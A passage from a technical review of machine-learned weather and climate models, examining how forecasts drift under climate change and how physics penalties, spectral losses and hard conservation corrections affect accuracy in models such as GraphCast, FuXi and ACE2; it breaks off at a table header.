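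The forecasts were skilful in all three climates, and their errors in near-surface temperature were about as large in 2049 as in 2023. Rackow and colleagues see this as a sign that the dynamics of weather over a few days don't change fundamentally as the climate warms. They note that the 2049 result may somewhat overstate the models' skill, because the simulation uses a version of the IFS, and AIFS and GraphCast were trained on IFS data.

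The forecasts drifted towards the climate of the training data. In 2049, AIFS's forecasts cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather's by 0.07 °C. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also cooled by 0.03 °C a day in 1955 and 2023, so the warmer climate of 2049 added about 0.04 °C a day of cooling, as in AIFS. In 1955, the AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed by 0.3 °C over ten days. GraphCast's global average hardly changed in 2049 because warming over the tropical oceans cancelled cooling over land.

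Over land, the drift was largest where the simulated climate had warmed most. The drift was also large over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. The forecasters received no information on sea ice, and they cooled the air as if the ice were still there. In the archive, that place usually had ice in that season, so the forecasters could use location and date as a stand-in for ice. This is the clearest candidate for a harmful spurious correlation in the climate tests. Ice does affect air temperature, but location and date no longer indicated whether ice was present.

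In some older networks, the influence of a different climate faded much faster. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) reran forecasts of the atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, behind the 2017 Oroville Dam emergency in California under past and future climate conditions. Compared with a physics-based model, AFNO and especially SFNO lost almost all of the future-climate signal within 24 hours.

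The problem already affects recent forecasts. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined forecasts for the five northern winters from 2020–21 to 2024–25. Nine days ahead, forecasts over land were too cold by an average of 0.45 °C for a version of FourCastNet and 0.07 °C for Pangu-Weather. The two models' forecasts most closely resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. The forecasts started from US analyses but were compared with ERA5, so differences between these datasets may account for part of the bias.

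The bias was largest at high temperatures. FourCastNet's hottest 10% of temperatures were 0.91 °C too cold, while its coldest 10% were about right. Pangu-Weather's hottest 10% were 0.34 °C too cold, and its coldest 10% were 0.12 °C too warm. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the networks were trained on too few examples of modern heat, since the archive holds two to three times as much data at the cold extreme as at the hot one.

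A general cold bias combined with smoothing is a simpler explanation that fits the numbers just as well. If the cold bias lowers all temperatures by s, and smoothing moves both extremes towards the middle by b, the hottest temperatures are too cold by s + b and the coldest are too warm by b − s. For FourCastNet, s and b are both about 0.45 °C, which is also its average bias. For Pangu-Weather, s is 0.11 °C, close to its average bias of 0.07 °C, and b is 0.23 °C. The stronger bias in the heat does not therefore require a shortage of hot examples, though it doesn't rule one out. Repeating the calculation for forecasts two days ahead, when there is less smoothing, would help to determine whether a shortage contributes.

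Landsberg and Barnes found a different pattern in the climate model ACE2, which takes the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. Its temperatures for 1996 to 2010 were 0.35 °C too low on average, with the largest bias in the coldest temperatures, which have warmed most. ACE2's training data excluded those years but included warmer ones from 2011 to 2019, so a lack of warm examples is unlikely to be the cause. The bias suggests that the model's output is pulled towards the average of its training data.

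### Telling the explanations apart

The possible causes predict different things, and an experiment can separate them if it changes one and holds the others fixed.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Too few extreme examples | Errors shrink when training includes similar events |
| Smoothing by the loss | Errors grow with lead time, affect hot and cold extremes alike, and largely disappear in individual ensemble members |
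| Errors in the archive | Forecasts match ERA5 but not independent observations |
| Spurious correlation | The forecast changes when researchers alter an input that should not matter |

The withheld-cyclone experiment isolates the effect of missing examples, because everything else stayed the same. Comparing ensembles reduces the effect of smoothing, and comparisons with station or best-track data check the archive's accuracy. None of these studies isolates reliance on spurious correlations.

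Errors caused by missing examples are particularly hard to distinguish from errors caused by spurious correlations. Adding the missing events to the training data would correct both, so an improvement could come from fixing either problem.

The wrong-date experiment with Aurora and AIFS suggests a way to test why forecasts in a warmer climate are pulled towards the old one. Researchers could start forecasts from the 2049 simulation and change only the date or location inputs. If the pull changed much faster than sunshine, snow and oceans could explain, the network would be relying on what those inputs implied in the old climate. If the pull stayed the same, a lack of warm training examples or missing information such as sea ice would be a more likely cause.

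## What does a physics penalty in training change?

In ordinary training, only the distance between the forecast and the archive counts. The most common way to add physics is to put a second term in the loss:

total loss = data loss + λ × physics loss

The data loss is the usual forecast error. The physics loss measures how far the forecast departs from a known physical relationship, and the weight λ sets how much that departure counts. Researchers call this a soft constraint because training can still produce a model that violates the relationship if the violation lowers the data loss enough.

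A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the archive contains an imbalance d where the physical equation requires zero, and the network forecasts an imbalance x. The loss is

(x − d)² + λx²

The training loss is smallest when x = d/(1 + λ), where d is the imbalance in the archive, x is the imbalance in the forecast, and λ is the weight of the physics penalty. With λ = 1 the forecast keeps half of the archive's imbalance, and with λ = 9 it keeps a tenth. No finite λ removes the imbalance completely, and every increase in λ moves the forecast further from the archive.

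*Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes neural networks that represent convection in the climate model ICON. The conventional formula for convection perfectly conserved enthalpy, a measure of heat content, while a network trained without physical penalties had the largest enthalpy errors. Networks trained with penalties on enthalpy, mass and momentum had smaller errors, but the model also blended their output with that of the conventional formula, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

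*GenONet* (2026) is a network that forecasts rain. Its training included a penalty based on the conservation of moisture, applied to the 30-minute forecasts, and the paper compares several weights for that penalty. With the best weight, the forecasts came closer to conserving moisture and were more accurate at all three rainfall intensities, especially the highest. Too large a weight made the forecasts less accurate.

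### Physics-informed neural networks

Soft constraints became widely known through *Physics-informed neural networks*, by Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2019). Their physics loss is the residual of a governing equation, the amount by which its two sides fail to match. In an earlier version, *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017), they demonstrated the method on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a wave that steepens into a shock:

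∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Here u is the speed of the fluid at position x and time t. Their network takes x and t as inputs and returns u. A computer can calculate the exact derivatives of a neural network, so it can insert them into the left-hand side of the equation and find the residual f at any point. The loss is

average of (u − known value)² + average of f²

The first average covers 100 points where u is known, all at the starting time or at the edges of the domain. The second covers 10,000 points throughout the domain for which the network receives no value of u. After about a minute of training on one graphics processor, the network matched the exact solution to within 0.07%.

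In this example, a network trained only on the 100 known values could predict almost anything in the interior of the domain, but only one solution fits both those values and the equation.

In other runs with the same 100 known values, the error was 27% when the researchers checked the equation at 4,000 points, 0.07% at 7,000 and 0.2% at 8,000. Raissi and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that training will find the best solution, and warn that the number of points could become a severe bottleneck in problems with more dimensions. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) lists the equations they tested, which have only one or two dimensions in space. Each network solves just one case, so a new starting state requires new training.

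### From one equation to the weather

A global forecaster has less need for a physics loss because ERA5 supplies a target at every grid point and time step, leaving no gaps for the equation to fill. The physics loss is also harder to write, because the full equations include processes such as cloud formation that the forecaster's outputs don't describe. Developers therefore usually penalize departures from a simpler relationship. ERA5 may not obey that relationship exactly. According to *WIND* (2026), this is partly why most learned forecasters do not enforce conservation laws.

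Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to the original method in *DeepPhysiNet*. One network reads the weather fields and generates some of the weights of several smaller networks, which take coordinates as inputs and have atmospheric equations in their loss. The model therefore does not need retraining for each new starting state. They tested it on forecasts from a US physics-based model at 200 weather stations in a region centred on China. DeepPhysiNet reduced the RMSE of temperature from 4.18 to 3.79 °C, compared with 4.10 °C for ECMWF's model, and also improved wind and humidity. These results measure only accuracy. They also do not show what the equations contributed, because the physics-based forecasts had received no statistical correction, and correcting them statistically could by itself explain much of the gain.

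The effect of a penalty also depends on whether the physical relationship is linear. A perfect network trained on squared error forecasts the average of all possible outcomes, which preserves linear relationships but has too little kinetic energy, a nonlinear quantity. A penalty on a linear relationship would therefore not change that network, though it can still help an imperfect one by steering it towards errors that satisfy the relationship. A penalty that restores the missing kinetic energy moves the forecast away from the average and should raise its squared error.

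### Hydrostatic balance as a penalty

Hydrostatic balance is very nearly linear. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, built it into a version of DLESyM, a small forecaster with 8.5 million adjustable numbers and temperatures on six pressure levels between 850 and 50 hPa. For each layer between two levels, they calculated the imbalance

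r = (T_lower + T_upper)/2 − g(Z_upper − Z_lower) / (R · ln(p_lower/p_upper))

T is the temperature with the usual correction for moisture, Z is the height of the pressure surface, g is gravity and R is the gas constant for dry air. The first term is the layer's average forecast temperature, and the second is the average temperature implied by the layer's forecast thickness. Between 850 and 700 hPa, each metre of thickness corresponds to about 0.18 K. A forecast thickness of 1,590 m implies 280 K. If the forecast temperatures average 281.2 K, the imbalance is 1.2 K.

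Subramaniam and colleagues first tried a hard constraint, which forces r to be exactly zero. The network predicted the heights of the pressure surfaces and the temperature at 850 hPa. The model then calculated the temperature at each higher level from the level below:

T_upper = 2g(Z_upper − Z_lower) / (R · ln(p_lower/p_upper)) − T_lower

This approach failed, which the researchers attribute to numerical errors that built up from level to level, the wide spacing of the levels, and the assumption that a layer's average temperature is halfway between the temperatures at its top and bottom.

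The formula is very sensitive to such errors. Between 850 and 700 hPa, a 10 m error in thickness changes the calculated upper temperature by 3.5 K. An error in the lower temperature passes to the next level at full size with the opposite sign, and then on to every level above. Even ERA5 does not satisfy the equation exactly with so few levels. Between 250 and 100 hPa, the researchers' settings imply a typical imbalance of about 2.4 K in ERA5, which the formula would turn into an error of nearly 5 K at the top of the layer. Hard constraints on other quantities, such as the total mass of dry air, have worked much better.

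The researchers then switched to a soft constraint that tolerates small imbalances:

f(r) = (r/α)² / (1 + exp(1 − (r/α)²))

The tolerance α depends on the layer. With α = 0.475 K, one of the settings for the layer between 850 and 700 hPa, the penalty is:

| Imbalance r | Ordinary squared penalty, (r/α)² | Error-tolerant penalty, f(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 K | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.475 K | 1.00 | 0.50 |
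| 0.6 K | 1.60 | 1.03 |
| 1.2 K | 6.38 | 6.35 |

The penalty f is almost as large as an ordinary squared penalty for the large imbalance, but less than a third as large for the small one. The training loss includes f for each layer, multiplied by 0.001 in the two lowest layers and 0.0001 in the three above them.

To choose α, the researchers measured the imbalance in ERA5 itself. They produced three versions of the model, with the tolerance α based on the 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of that imbalance. A lower percentile gives a smaller α and a stricter penalty. For the layer between 850 and 700 hPa, the three values of α were 0.211, 0.475 and 1.213 K.

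### Better ten-day forecasts from a worse single step

The penalty made forecasts worse over a single time step but improved longer ones. Over a single step, the stricter the penalty, the larger the error in the heights of the 500 and 250 hPa surfaces on validation data, the data held back to monitor training. In longer forecasts started twice a week through 2017 and 2018, the model without the penalty had the highest errors in height and wind speed at 850, 500 and 250 hPa. The height forecasts improved substantially from about day seven, and the model with the strictest penalty generally did best. Its error in the height of the 850 hPa surface reached 60 m about a day later than the original model's. Forecasts of temperature and humidity at 850 hPa barely changed.

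Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that the size of the error in one step matters less than whether it violates hydrostatic balance. An imbalance in one forecast becomes part of the input for the next, so reducing it early could prevent larger errors later. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The forecasts also became better balanced. In the two lowest layers, the strictest version's imbalance fell from about 0.7 K to less than 0.05 K within the first few days. The researchers found a larger imbalance, about 0.2 K, at low levels in ERA5 with all 37 of its levels. Because the halfway rule for a layer's temperature is only an approximation, a realistic forecast on six levels should show some imbalance, so a value near zero is not necessarily more realistic.

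In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma in 2017, the model trained without the penalty put strong winds north-west of the eye, where the pressure gradient was too weak to support them and the temperature was inconsistent with the heights. The strictest version avoided these errors and had slightly stronger winds on the eastern side of the eye. Both versions placed the storm too far north-east.

The study measured accuracy and physical consistency, but its comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers trained the original model for 400 passes through the data, then continued training it with the penalty added. They do not report a version that received the same extra training without the penalty, so some of the gain may come from the extra training alone. The differences between the three tolerances are stronger evidence of the penalty's effect, because all three versions received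 extra training with a penalty and the gain grew as the penalty became stricter. Second, the test years, 2017 and 2018, fall within the validation period of 2016 to 2019, so they were not fully independent of the model's development.

These years also have nearly the same climate as the training data, so the study did not test whether the penalty helps under distribution shift or whether the network came to depend on different inputs.

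### Penalties that only approximate the physics

Many weather models use looser penalties. Saleem, Salim and Purcell (2026), in *PINN-Cast*, added two to a transformer, a common type of neural network, on a very coarse grid of 32 by 64 points. One penalizes the difference between the kinetic energy of the forecast wind and that of the archived wind. The other is the average square of

∂T/∂t + u ∂T/∂x + v ∂T/∂y

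This expression is zero if temperatures change only because the wind carries warmer or colder air. Real air also warms and cools through sunlight, condensation and vertical motion, so even a perfect forecast would receive a penalty. The calculation also treats the distance between grid points as the same everywhere, although the east–west distance at 60 degrees latitude is half that at the equator. Saleem and colleagues state that their terms "do not enforce strict conservation laws" and only encourage physically consistent forecasts.

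PINN-Cast had lower errors than two other learned models for temperature and wind near the ground and for temperature at 850 hPa, at every lead time from 6 to 36 hours. Its RMSE for temperature two metres above the ground a day ahead was 1.18 K, compared with 1.40 K for the better of the other two. But PINN-Cast also has a different architecture, with a new attention mechanism and a differential-equation solver inside each block of the network. Saleem and colleagues tested each architectural change separately and the complete model with both changes and the physics penalties, but they did not test both changes together without the penalties. The results therefore don't show how much the penalties helped.

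The evaluation measured only forecast accuracy in 2017 and 2018, not physical consistency, which the penalties were meant to improve.

### An equation where observations are sparse

A physics loss should be most useful where data are scarce, as in the original work on Burgers' equation. Goodarzvand Chegini, Shivanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse-Observation Atmospheric Thermal Forecasting*, tested this on temperature forecasts one to three hours ahead. Their equation describes potential temperature θ, the temperature a parcel of dry air would have if it moved to a pressure of 1000 hPa without gaining or losing heat:

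∂θ/∂t + u ∂θ/∂x + v ∂θ/∂y + ω ∂θ/∂p = Q

The terms with u, v and ω describe transport by the horizontal wind and vertical motion, and Q is heating and cooling. The researchers estimated Q with a five-coefficient formula, fitted to the previous 12 hours and then kept fixed. They trained a new small network for each starting time and used temperatures from only a fraction of the grid points. The network also received the actual future winds and humidity from ERA5, which a real forecaster would not have.

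Goodarzvand Chegini and colleagues compared the network with four simpler methods. One assumed that temperatures would stay the same, and another extended the recent trend. The third was a network with the same architecture but without the equation. The fourth also received the future winds and humidity, but not the equation. It is the most useful comparison because, if the physics-informed network beats it, access to the future winds cannot be the whole explanation.

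The table shows how much lower the physics-informed network's RMSE was than that of the best of the four methods, chosen for each case after the fact. Negative numbers mean the network's RMSE was higher.

| Region and share of temperatures available | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, all | 8.1% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Oklahoma, 25% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 16.9% |
| Oklahoma, 5% | 1.4% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
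| Alabama, 10% | 4.6% | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| Montana, 25 locations | −8.4% | −14.0% | −17.5% |

The advantage grew with lead time, which makes sense because the wind has longer to move the air, but it did not grow as observations became scarcer. In Alabama, two other arrangements of the observation points gave similar three-hour gains of 23.6% and 24.4%.

The researchers attribute the failure in Montana to high terrain. The 925 hPa level, one of the three in their model, lies below or too close to the ground there. The starting temperatures may also be a problem. The best simple method had errors of about 2.95 K at all three lead times, more than seven times its one-hour error in Alabama. Because the error was already large after an hour and then stayed about the same, it probably came mainly from reconstructing the initial temperatures from 25 locations. If so, the Montana test provides little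 evidence about how well the equation describes the movement of heat there.

This is the clearest evidence among these studies that an equation can add information, but it applies to small networks that learn from 12 hours of local data. A global forecaster is trained on decades of data in which winds carry warm and cold air, so the same equation may add much less. The evaluation measured only accuracy against ERA5, for four starting times in each test period in summer 2026. The researchers trained new networks each time, so they tested whether the method works in other regions, but not whether a trained network does.

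### Matching the spectrum

Another group of losses penalizes the difference between a physically meaningful quantity calculated from the forecast and the same quantity calculated from the archive. These losses contain no physical equation. Several are designed to reduce the blurring that squared error encourages.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, separated the squared error into parts for waves of different lengths. For each length, let A be the amplitude of the waves in the forecast, B their amplitude in the archive, and C the coherence, which measures how well the two patterns line up and is 1 when they match perfectly. The squared error is then

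(A − B)² + 2AB(1 − C)

If C is less than 1, a network can lower this error by making its waves weaker. The minimum is at A = C × B, so waves with a coherence of 0.5 end up with half their true amplitude. Subich and colleagues changed the second term:

(A − B)² + 2 max(A², B²)(1 − C)

Weakening the waves no longer reduces the second term. With B = 1 and C = 0.5, halving the forecast's amplitude from its full value lowers the ordinary squared error from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25.

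The researchers continued training GraphCast with the new loss on several graphics processors, using about 26 processor-days in total. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km. The new version kept nearly the right amount of energy down to about 160 km, but had too much at shorter wavelengths in long forecasts. The researchers call this an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km, although the first figure marks where the original model lost energy and the second marks where the new version began to have too much.

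The new version also predicted stronger tropical cyclones. In forecasts for June to September 2022, the original model made them too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The new version matched the intensity in ECMWF's analyses, which somewhat underestimate it. Errors in the storms' positions stayed about the same. Forecasts of strong winds at North American weather stations became more realistic, but short-range rain forecasts got worse, probably because rain is localized and never negative, and so poorly suited to a method based on waves.

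Subich and colleagues also gave GraphCast the same extra training with other losses, the control missing from the hydrostatic study. They treated nine forecasts with different starting times as an ensemble and scored it with the CRPS, where lower is better. For geopotential at 500 hPa, the scores in m²/s² were:

| Version of GraphCast | 5 days ahead | 7.5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 162.5 |
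| Extra training with squared error | 82.1 | 155.7 |
| Extra training with absolute error | 80.6 | 155.4 |
| Extra training with the new loss | 80.5 | 153.3 |

At 7.5 days, extra training with the ordinary loss produced about three quarters of the total improvement. Across four variables and three lead times, absolute error scored best in eight of twelve cases and the new loss in the other four. Neither squared error nor absolute error removed the blurring, so the sharper forecasts came from the new loss. Much of the gain in this accuracy score, however, came from the additional training. Extra training could also explain part of the hydrostatic study's gain in accuracy.

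Subich and colleagues tested forecasts for 2022, measuring their accuracy and how realistic their spectrum and extremes were. They say they have not yet shown that the forecasts behave better outside the training distribution, for example in simulations of future climates.

An older paper, *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023), attributes blurring to networks learning large waves first, after which the training signal for small waves becomes too weak. It shows that in a simple one-layer network this signal shrinks exponentially as waves get shorter. In the authors' view, more data, longer training or a bigger network would not fix this. They used a loss term that compares spectra, a more accurate time-stepping method and a correction during rollouts, and their simulations stayed stable for hundreds of years. This is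 evidence about long-term stability, but it does not show how much the loss term contributed. Subich and colleagues found that the amplitude of small waves in GraphCast closely followed their coherence during training, as the calculation for squared error predicts. This suggests that the squared-error loss caused most of GraphCast's blurring.

### Gradients and wind speed in FastNet

Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, tested three changes to the loss on a version of the Met Office's learned forecaster with a grid spacing of about 100 km. They expected that many sets of weights might give nearly the same squared error, so adding a term to the loss could select one with more realistic forecasts.

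Their first change was to use a variant of the spectral loss from Subich and colleagues. It kept more energy at wavelengths between roughly 400 and 4,000 km and raised RMSE by a few percent. In forecasts of Hurricane Ian, it made the peak winds more realistic, but the versions of the model trained on the spectral loss and on squared error both underestimated the fall in pressure. Among the strongest winds of 2022, the squared-error version more often forecast pressure that was too low together with winds that were too weak. These errors are physically inconsistent because lower pressure at a storm's centre usually brings stronger winds. The spectral version's errors in pressure and wind were more consistent with each other, though the difference was subtle.

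The spectral loss did not remove a honeycomb pattern in the forecasts that matched the positions of the network's internal mesh points. The pattern was clearest in the geostrophic wind, which Dunstan and colleagues calculated from the slope of the pressure surfaces. Their second change was therefore to penalize errors in horizontal gradients as well as in the fields themselves. A 400 km wave is ten times as steep as a 4,000 km wave of the same height, so a squared gradient error gives the short wave a hundred times as much weight.

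This removed the honeycomb from the forecasts of Storm Ciarán in November 2023, even five days ahead. But RMSE rose, and the five-day forecast put the storm's centre too far west. When the researchers introduced the gradients only at the end of training, RMSE quickly got worse, and the honeycomb faded only after extensive further training. The researchers examined the forecasts but not what they depended on, so the network may still depend on its mesh even when no pattern is visible.

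The third change concerned wind, whose eastward and northward components most forecasters predict separately. Training on the squared error of these components makes forecast winds too slow when the direction is uncertain. If the direction is wrong by 30 degrees, the speed with the smallest error is 87% of the true speed. Dunstan and colleagues replaced the components in the loss with speed and direction, and gave speed five times the weight of direction. Forecast winds became faster and closer to ERA5, though the strongest were still too weak. Direction became less accurate at high wind speeds, as one would expect from the weights.

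FastNet v1.1 combined all three changes, and its RMSE was very similar to that of the model trained on squared error alone. It kept the more realistic spectrum and winds and had less of the honeycomb pattern. It also had a lower RMSE than the Met Office's physics-based global model for most variables up to seven days ahead, but not for the height of the 500 hPa surface at short lead times. These evaluations measured accuracy and consistency, mostly against ERA5 in 2022, and none tested the model in a different climate.

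Dunstan and colleagues call their results a proof of principle, because they had not searched for the best weights for the new terms. They point out that training a model to produce an ensemble can remove the blurring without a spectral loss. They expect their changes to work in such models too, perhaps with a smaller trade-off between realism and RMSE.

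## What does enforcing a conservation law exactly change?

Unlike a physics penalty, a hard constraint removes violations of a law completely, apart from rounding errors, by adjusting the output after the network's last layer. Developers have used hard constraints mainly to close the global budgets of dry air, water and energy. The effect on forecast accuracy is smaller and less consistent than the effect on violations, and much of it seems to come from how the correction changes training.

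Enforcing a global budget avoids the build-up of errors that made the hard hydrostatic constraint fail, because it needs only one correction factor per time step and that factor is usually close to 1.

### Four corrections in a fixed order

*Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) adds four corrections to FuXi that run after every six-hour step.

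| Order | Law | What the correction changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humidity and rain cannot be negative | Sets negative values to zero |
| 2 | The mass of dry air stays at its initial value | Humidity below the 600 hPa level |
| 3 | Atmospheric water changes by evaporation minus rain | Rain, by one factor everywhere |
| 4 | Atmospheric energy changes by the net flow from space and the surface | Temperature, using one factor everywhere |

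The order of the corrections matters because each one changes quantities that the later ones use. Setting negative humidity to zero adds water to the air, and the dry-air correction changes humidity again, so both have to come before the water-budget correction. The energy correction comes last because it changes only temperature, which does not appear in the other three laws.

The water correction is the easiest to follow by hand. For the rain P in each grid cell, it calculates

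P* = P × (E − ΔW) / P_mean

where E is the global average evaporation over the six hours, ΔW is the rise in the water held by the atmosphere, and P_mean is the network's global average rain. Suppose evaporation is 0.70 mm and atmospheric water rises by 0.05 mm. Global rain must then average 0.65 mm. If the network forecast 0.75 mm, the correction multiplies the rain in every cell by 0.65/0.75, or 0.87. A 10 mm storm in the wrong place becomes an 8.7 mm storm in the wrong place, and a dry cell stays dry.

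The correction also relies on the network's own evaporation forecast. Suppose the true evaporation was 0.75 mm and the true rain 0.70 mm, and the network got the rain right but forecast only 0.70 mm of evaporation. The water budget is then off by 0.05 mm. The correction balances it by lowering the rain to 0.65 mm, so the forecast obeys the law but its rain is now wrong.

The energy correction is usually tiny. Without corrections, FuXi's energy budget was off by around 10¹⁶ W, or about 20 W per square metre of the globe. Correcting an error of that size over six hours changes the temperature by only about 0.04 °C.

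### FuXi with and without the corrections

Sha and colleagues trained two versions of FuXi on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, one with the corrections and one without. Both had a grid spacing of 1°, about 110 km at the equator. The researchers then compared ten-day forecasts started twice a day throughout 2020 and 2021.

The corrections made the error in the water budget at least a million times smaller and the error in the energy budget about ten million times smaller. The dry-air error fell by only 80–95%, because the computer's arithmetic was not precise enough to remove the rest.

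Rain forecasts improved most. Sha and colleagues scored them with SEEPS, which classifies each day at each location as dry, light rain or heavy rain, and penalizes forecasts in the wrong category. Plain FuXi did worse than ECMWF's HRES, by about 20% in the first two days. FuXi with the corrections was slightly worse than HRES up to day three and 5–7% better after that. They summarize this as a 5–7% gain in precipitation skill, but that figure is relative to HRES, and the gain over plain FuXi was probably larger.

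For wind, temperature and pressure, the corrected version was more accurate than plain FuXi from about day four, and the gap grew with lead time. Forecasts of the height and temperature of the 500 hPa surface improved most. Both versions had errors 5–10% lower than HRES at day ten, so the corrections account for only part of that margin. Errors in heat flow from the surface and in radiation to space fell by just 0.3–0.5%.

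The correction did not improve the energy spectra. Both versions lost energy to the same degree at wavelengths shorter than about 1,000 km. This is unsurprising, because a global budget does not determine how energy is divided between large and small waves. The equal loss also means that the corrected version did not lower its RMSE by blurring its forecasts more.

Sha and colleagues did not test the corrections one at a time, so their experiment can't show which of them helped. They say that most of the gains in fields other than rain have no established explanation, but suggest that the corrections stop the forecast from gradually losing moisture and heat, and that better temperature and humidity forecasts then improve the other fields. They report one training run of each version, so it is unclear how much of the smaller gains was due to chance.

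### How one factor can reduce drizzle

The rain scores improved because the corrected version produced less false drizzle. Plain FuXi forecast light rain over dry places such as the Sahara and the South Pole, and its global rain total was about 3% higher than the corrected version's. Multiplying a finished forecast by 0.97 would remove the 3% excess but leave nearly all of that drizzle, so the improvement must have come mostly from training.

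Sha and colleagues offer an explanation that the water example can illustrate. Suppose the network puts a global average of 0.65 mm of rain in the right places and adds 0.10 mm of false drizzle. The correction scales both by 0.87, which leaves 0.087 mm of drizzle and weakens the real rain to 0.56 mm. Because the training loss compares this corrected rain with ERA5, the false drizzle now increases the loss in both the dry places and the storms, so training discourages it more strongly.

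ERA5 contains too much drizzle, and the researchers used it both to train FuXi and to score the forecasts. They argue that the benefit is real because the correction counteracts this fault in the data.

### The dry-air correction also fixes the amount of water

The dry-air correction has a side effect that follows from the way FuXi represents the atmosphere. It uses fixed pressure levels, and the calculation covers the air between 1 and 1000 hPa. The weight of air between two fixed pressures is always the same, so

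mass of dry air + mass of water = constant

If the correction holds the first term at its initial value, it also holds the second. In the worked example, this correction would cancel the 0.05 mm rise in atmospheric water before the water correction began, so global rain would have to equal evaporation, 0.70 mm.

Sha and colleagues report that the dry-air correction damped swings in total water, which they count as a benefit. But the real total rises and falls with the seasons, so the correction is stricter than the conservation law. The effect over ten days is probably small. In a long climate simulation, the correction would stop the atmosphere from becoming moister as it warmed.

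Other developers avoid this by correcting surface pressure instead of humidity. *CAMulator* (2025), which describes a learned climate model, and *ACE2* both take this approach. Changing the surface pressure adds or removes air, which leaves the water content free to vary. ACE2's simulations follow the rise in atmospheric water over the past 80 years.

### ACE2's corrections

ACE2 replaced an earlier model that had no hard constraints. *ACE* (2023) reports that that model's water budget was usually off by less than 0.1 mm a day but sometimes by as much as 0.4 mm, and that its dry-air pressure varied by up to 150 Pa.

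ACE2 sets negative water values to zero, adds the same number to the surface pressure everywhere to conserve dry air, and multiplies rain everywhere by the same factor to close the global water budget. It then closes the budget in each column of air, where the change in water equals evaporation minus rain plus the water that winds carry in. ACE2 calculates the water carried by winds from the other terms, so the column budget always closes, but an error in a column's rain causes an equal error in the calculated transport.

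ACE2's developers also trained versions without some of these constraints. With none of them, dry-air pressure deviated by up to 20 Pa and the water budget by more than 0.2 mm a day at some time steps. The dry-air constraint consistently reduced the bias in average surface pressure. The water constraint reduced rain and evaporation biases in the runs they show, but not in every model they trained. Errors in the geographical pattern of pressure, water, rain and evaporation hardly changed, which the developers expected because the constraints apply to global averages.

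A closed water budget is also weak evidence that rain and evaporation are right, because the budget closes whether both rise or both fall by the same amount. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the direction matters in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*. A sudden increase in carbon dioxide slows the loss of heat from the air, so less vapour condenses, and global rain and evaporation both fall within days. The standard version of ACE did not reproduce this, and constraints on moisture alone did not fix it. The researchers got the right response by redesigning the network so that the rain in each cell depended on the air above it and in the neighbouring cells.

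ACE2 has a related weakness, even though it conserves dry air and water exactly. When its developers held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the oceans warm as they did in reality, the simulation lost much of its near-surface warming, mainly over land at high latitudes. Physically, most of that warming should have remained.

Constraints applied at each location can correct more than a constraint on a global total. The simplest is a bound, such as a minimum of zero for rain. ECMWF added such bounds to the single-forecast AIFS in its 2025 update and reported substantially better rain forecasts. Developers can also build in a formula that links variables at one location. For example, a network can predict two of temperature, dew point and relative humidity and calculate the third, which keeps the three consistent. Networks that correct temperature and humidity forecasts from physics-based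 models have used constraints like this for several years.

### When the correction hides a worsening network

A correction that always closes the budget can make it hard to notice that the network is getting worse. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, found this while training a new version of CAMulator. As in the FuXi study, which all three had also worked on, they calculated the loss from the rain after the water correction.

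Over 18 passes through the training data, the correction the network needed grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. Its uncorrected global rain went from 4.0% to 19.8% below the target, while the corrected rain went from 1.7% to 0.5% below. The water budget closed at every step.

The network's total rain can drift because the correction rescales it to match the budget. If the network forecasts 0.75 mm of rain on average and the budget requires 0.65 mm, the correction multiplies the rain in every cell by 0.87. If the network halves its rain everywhere, the factor doubles to 1.73 and the corrected rain in each cell does not change. The loss does not change either, so it does not stop the total from drifting. The loss does detect false drizzle, because drizzle changes the pattern of the rain. The researchers did not establish why the drift was downward.

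Two changes fixed the problem: calculating the loss from the network's uncorrected rain, and adding a soft penalty on the size of the correction. The hard correction still applied to the final output. The required correction fell from 24% to less than 1% within one pass through the data. In four shorter runs that tested the changes separately, either one prevented the drift.

This failure of the network did not necessarily affect the forecasts. Chapman and colleagues did not show that the corrected forecasts got worse, or that the repair made them better. But the finding makes a closed budget weaker evidence that a network has learned to conserve water. ACE2 applies the same water correction before its loss is computed, and neither its published results nor those of the FuXi study include the size of the correction. CAMulator's drift occurred while the researchers were retraining only about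 18% of its weights, so it may not have happened in ACE2 or the FuXi study.

### Switching the corrections on and off

Researchers can separate a network's skill from the effect of its corrections by switching the corrections on or off during training and again during forecasting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with ACE2 in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*. They trained the published model further with or without the corrections, then tested forecasts for months in 1940.

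With the corrections on at both stages, errors were lower than with the corrections off at both stages, but by only a few percent.

| Reduction in RMSE with corrections | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
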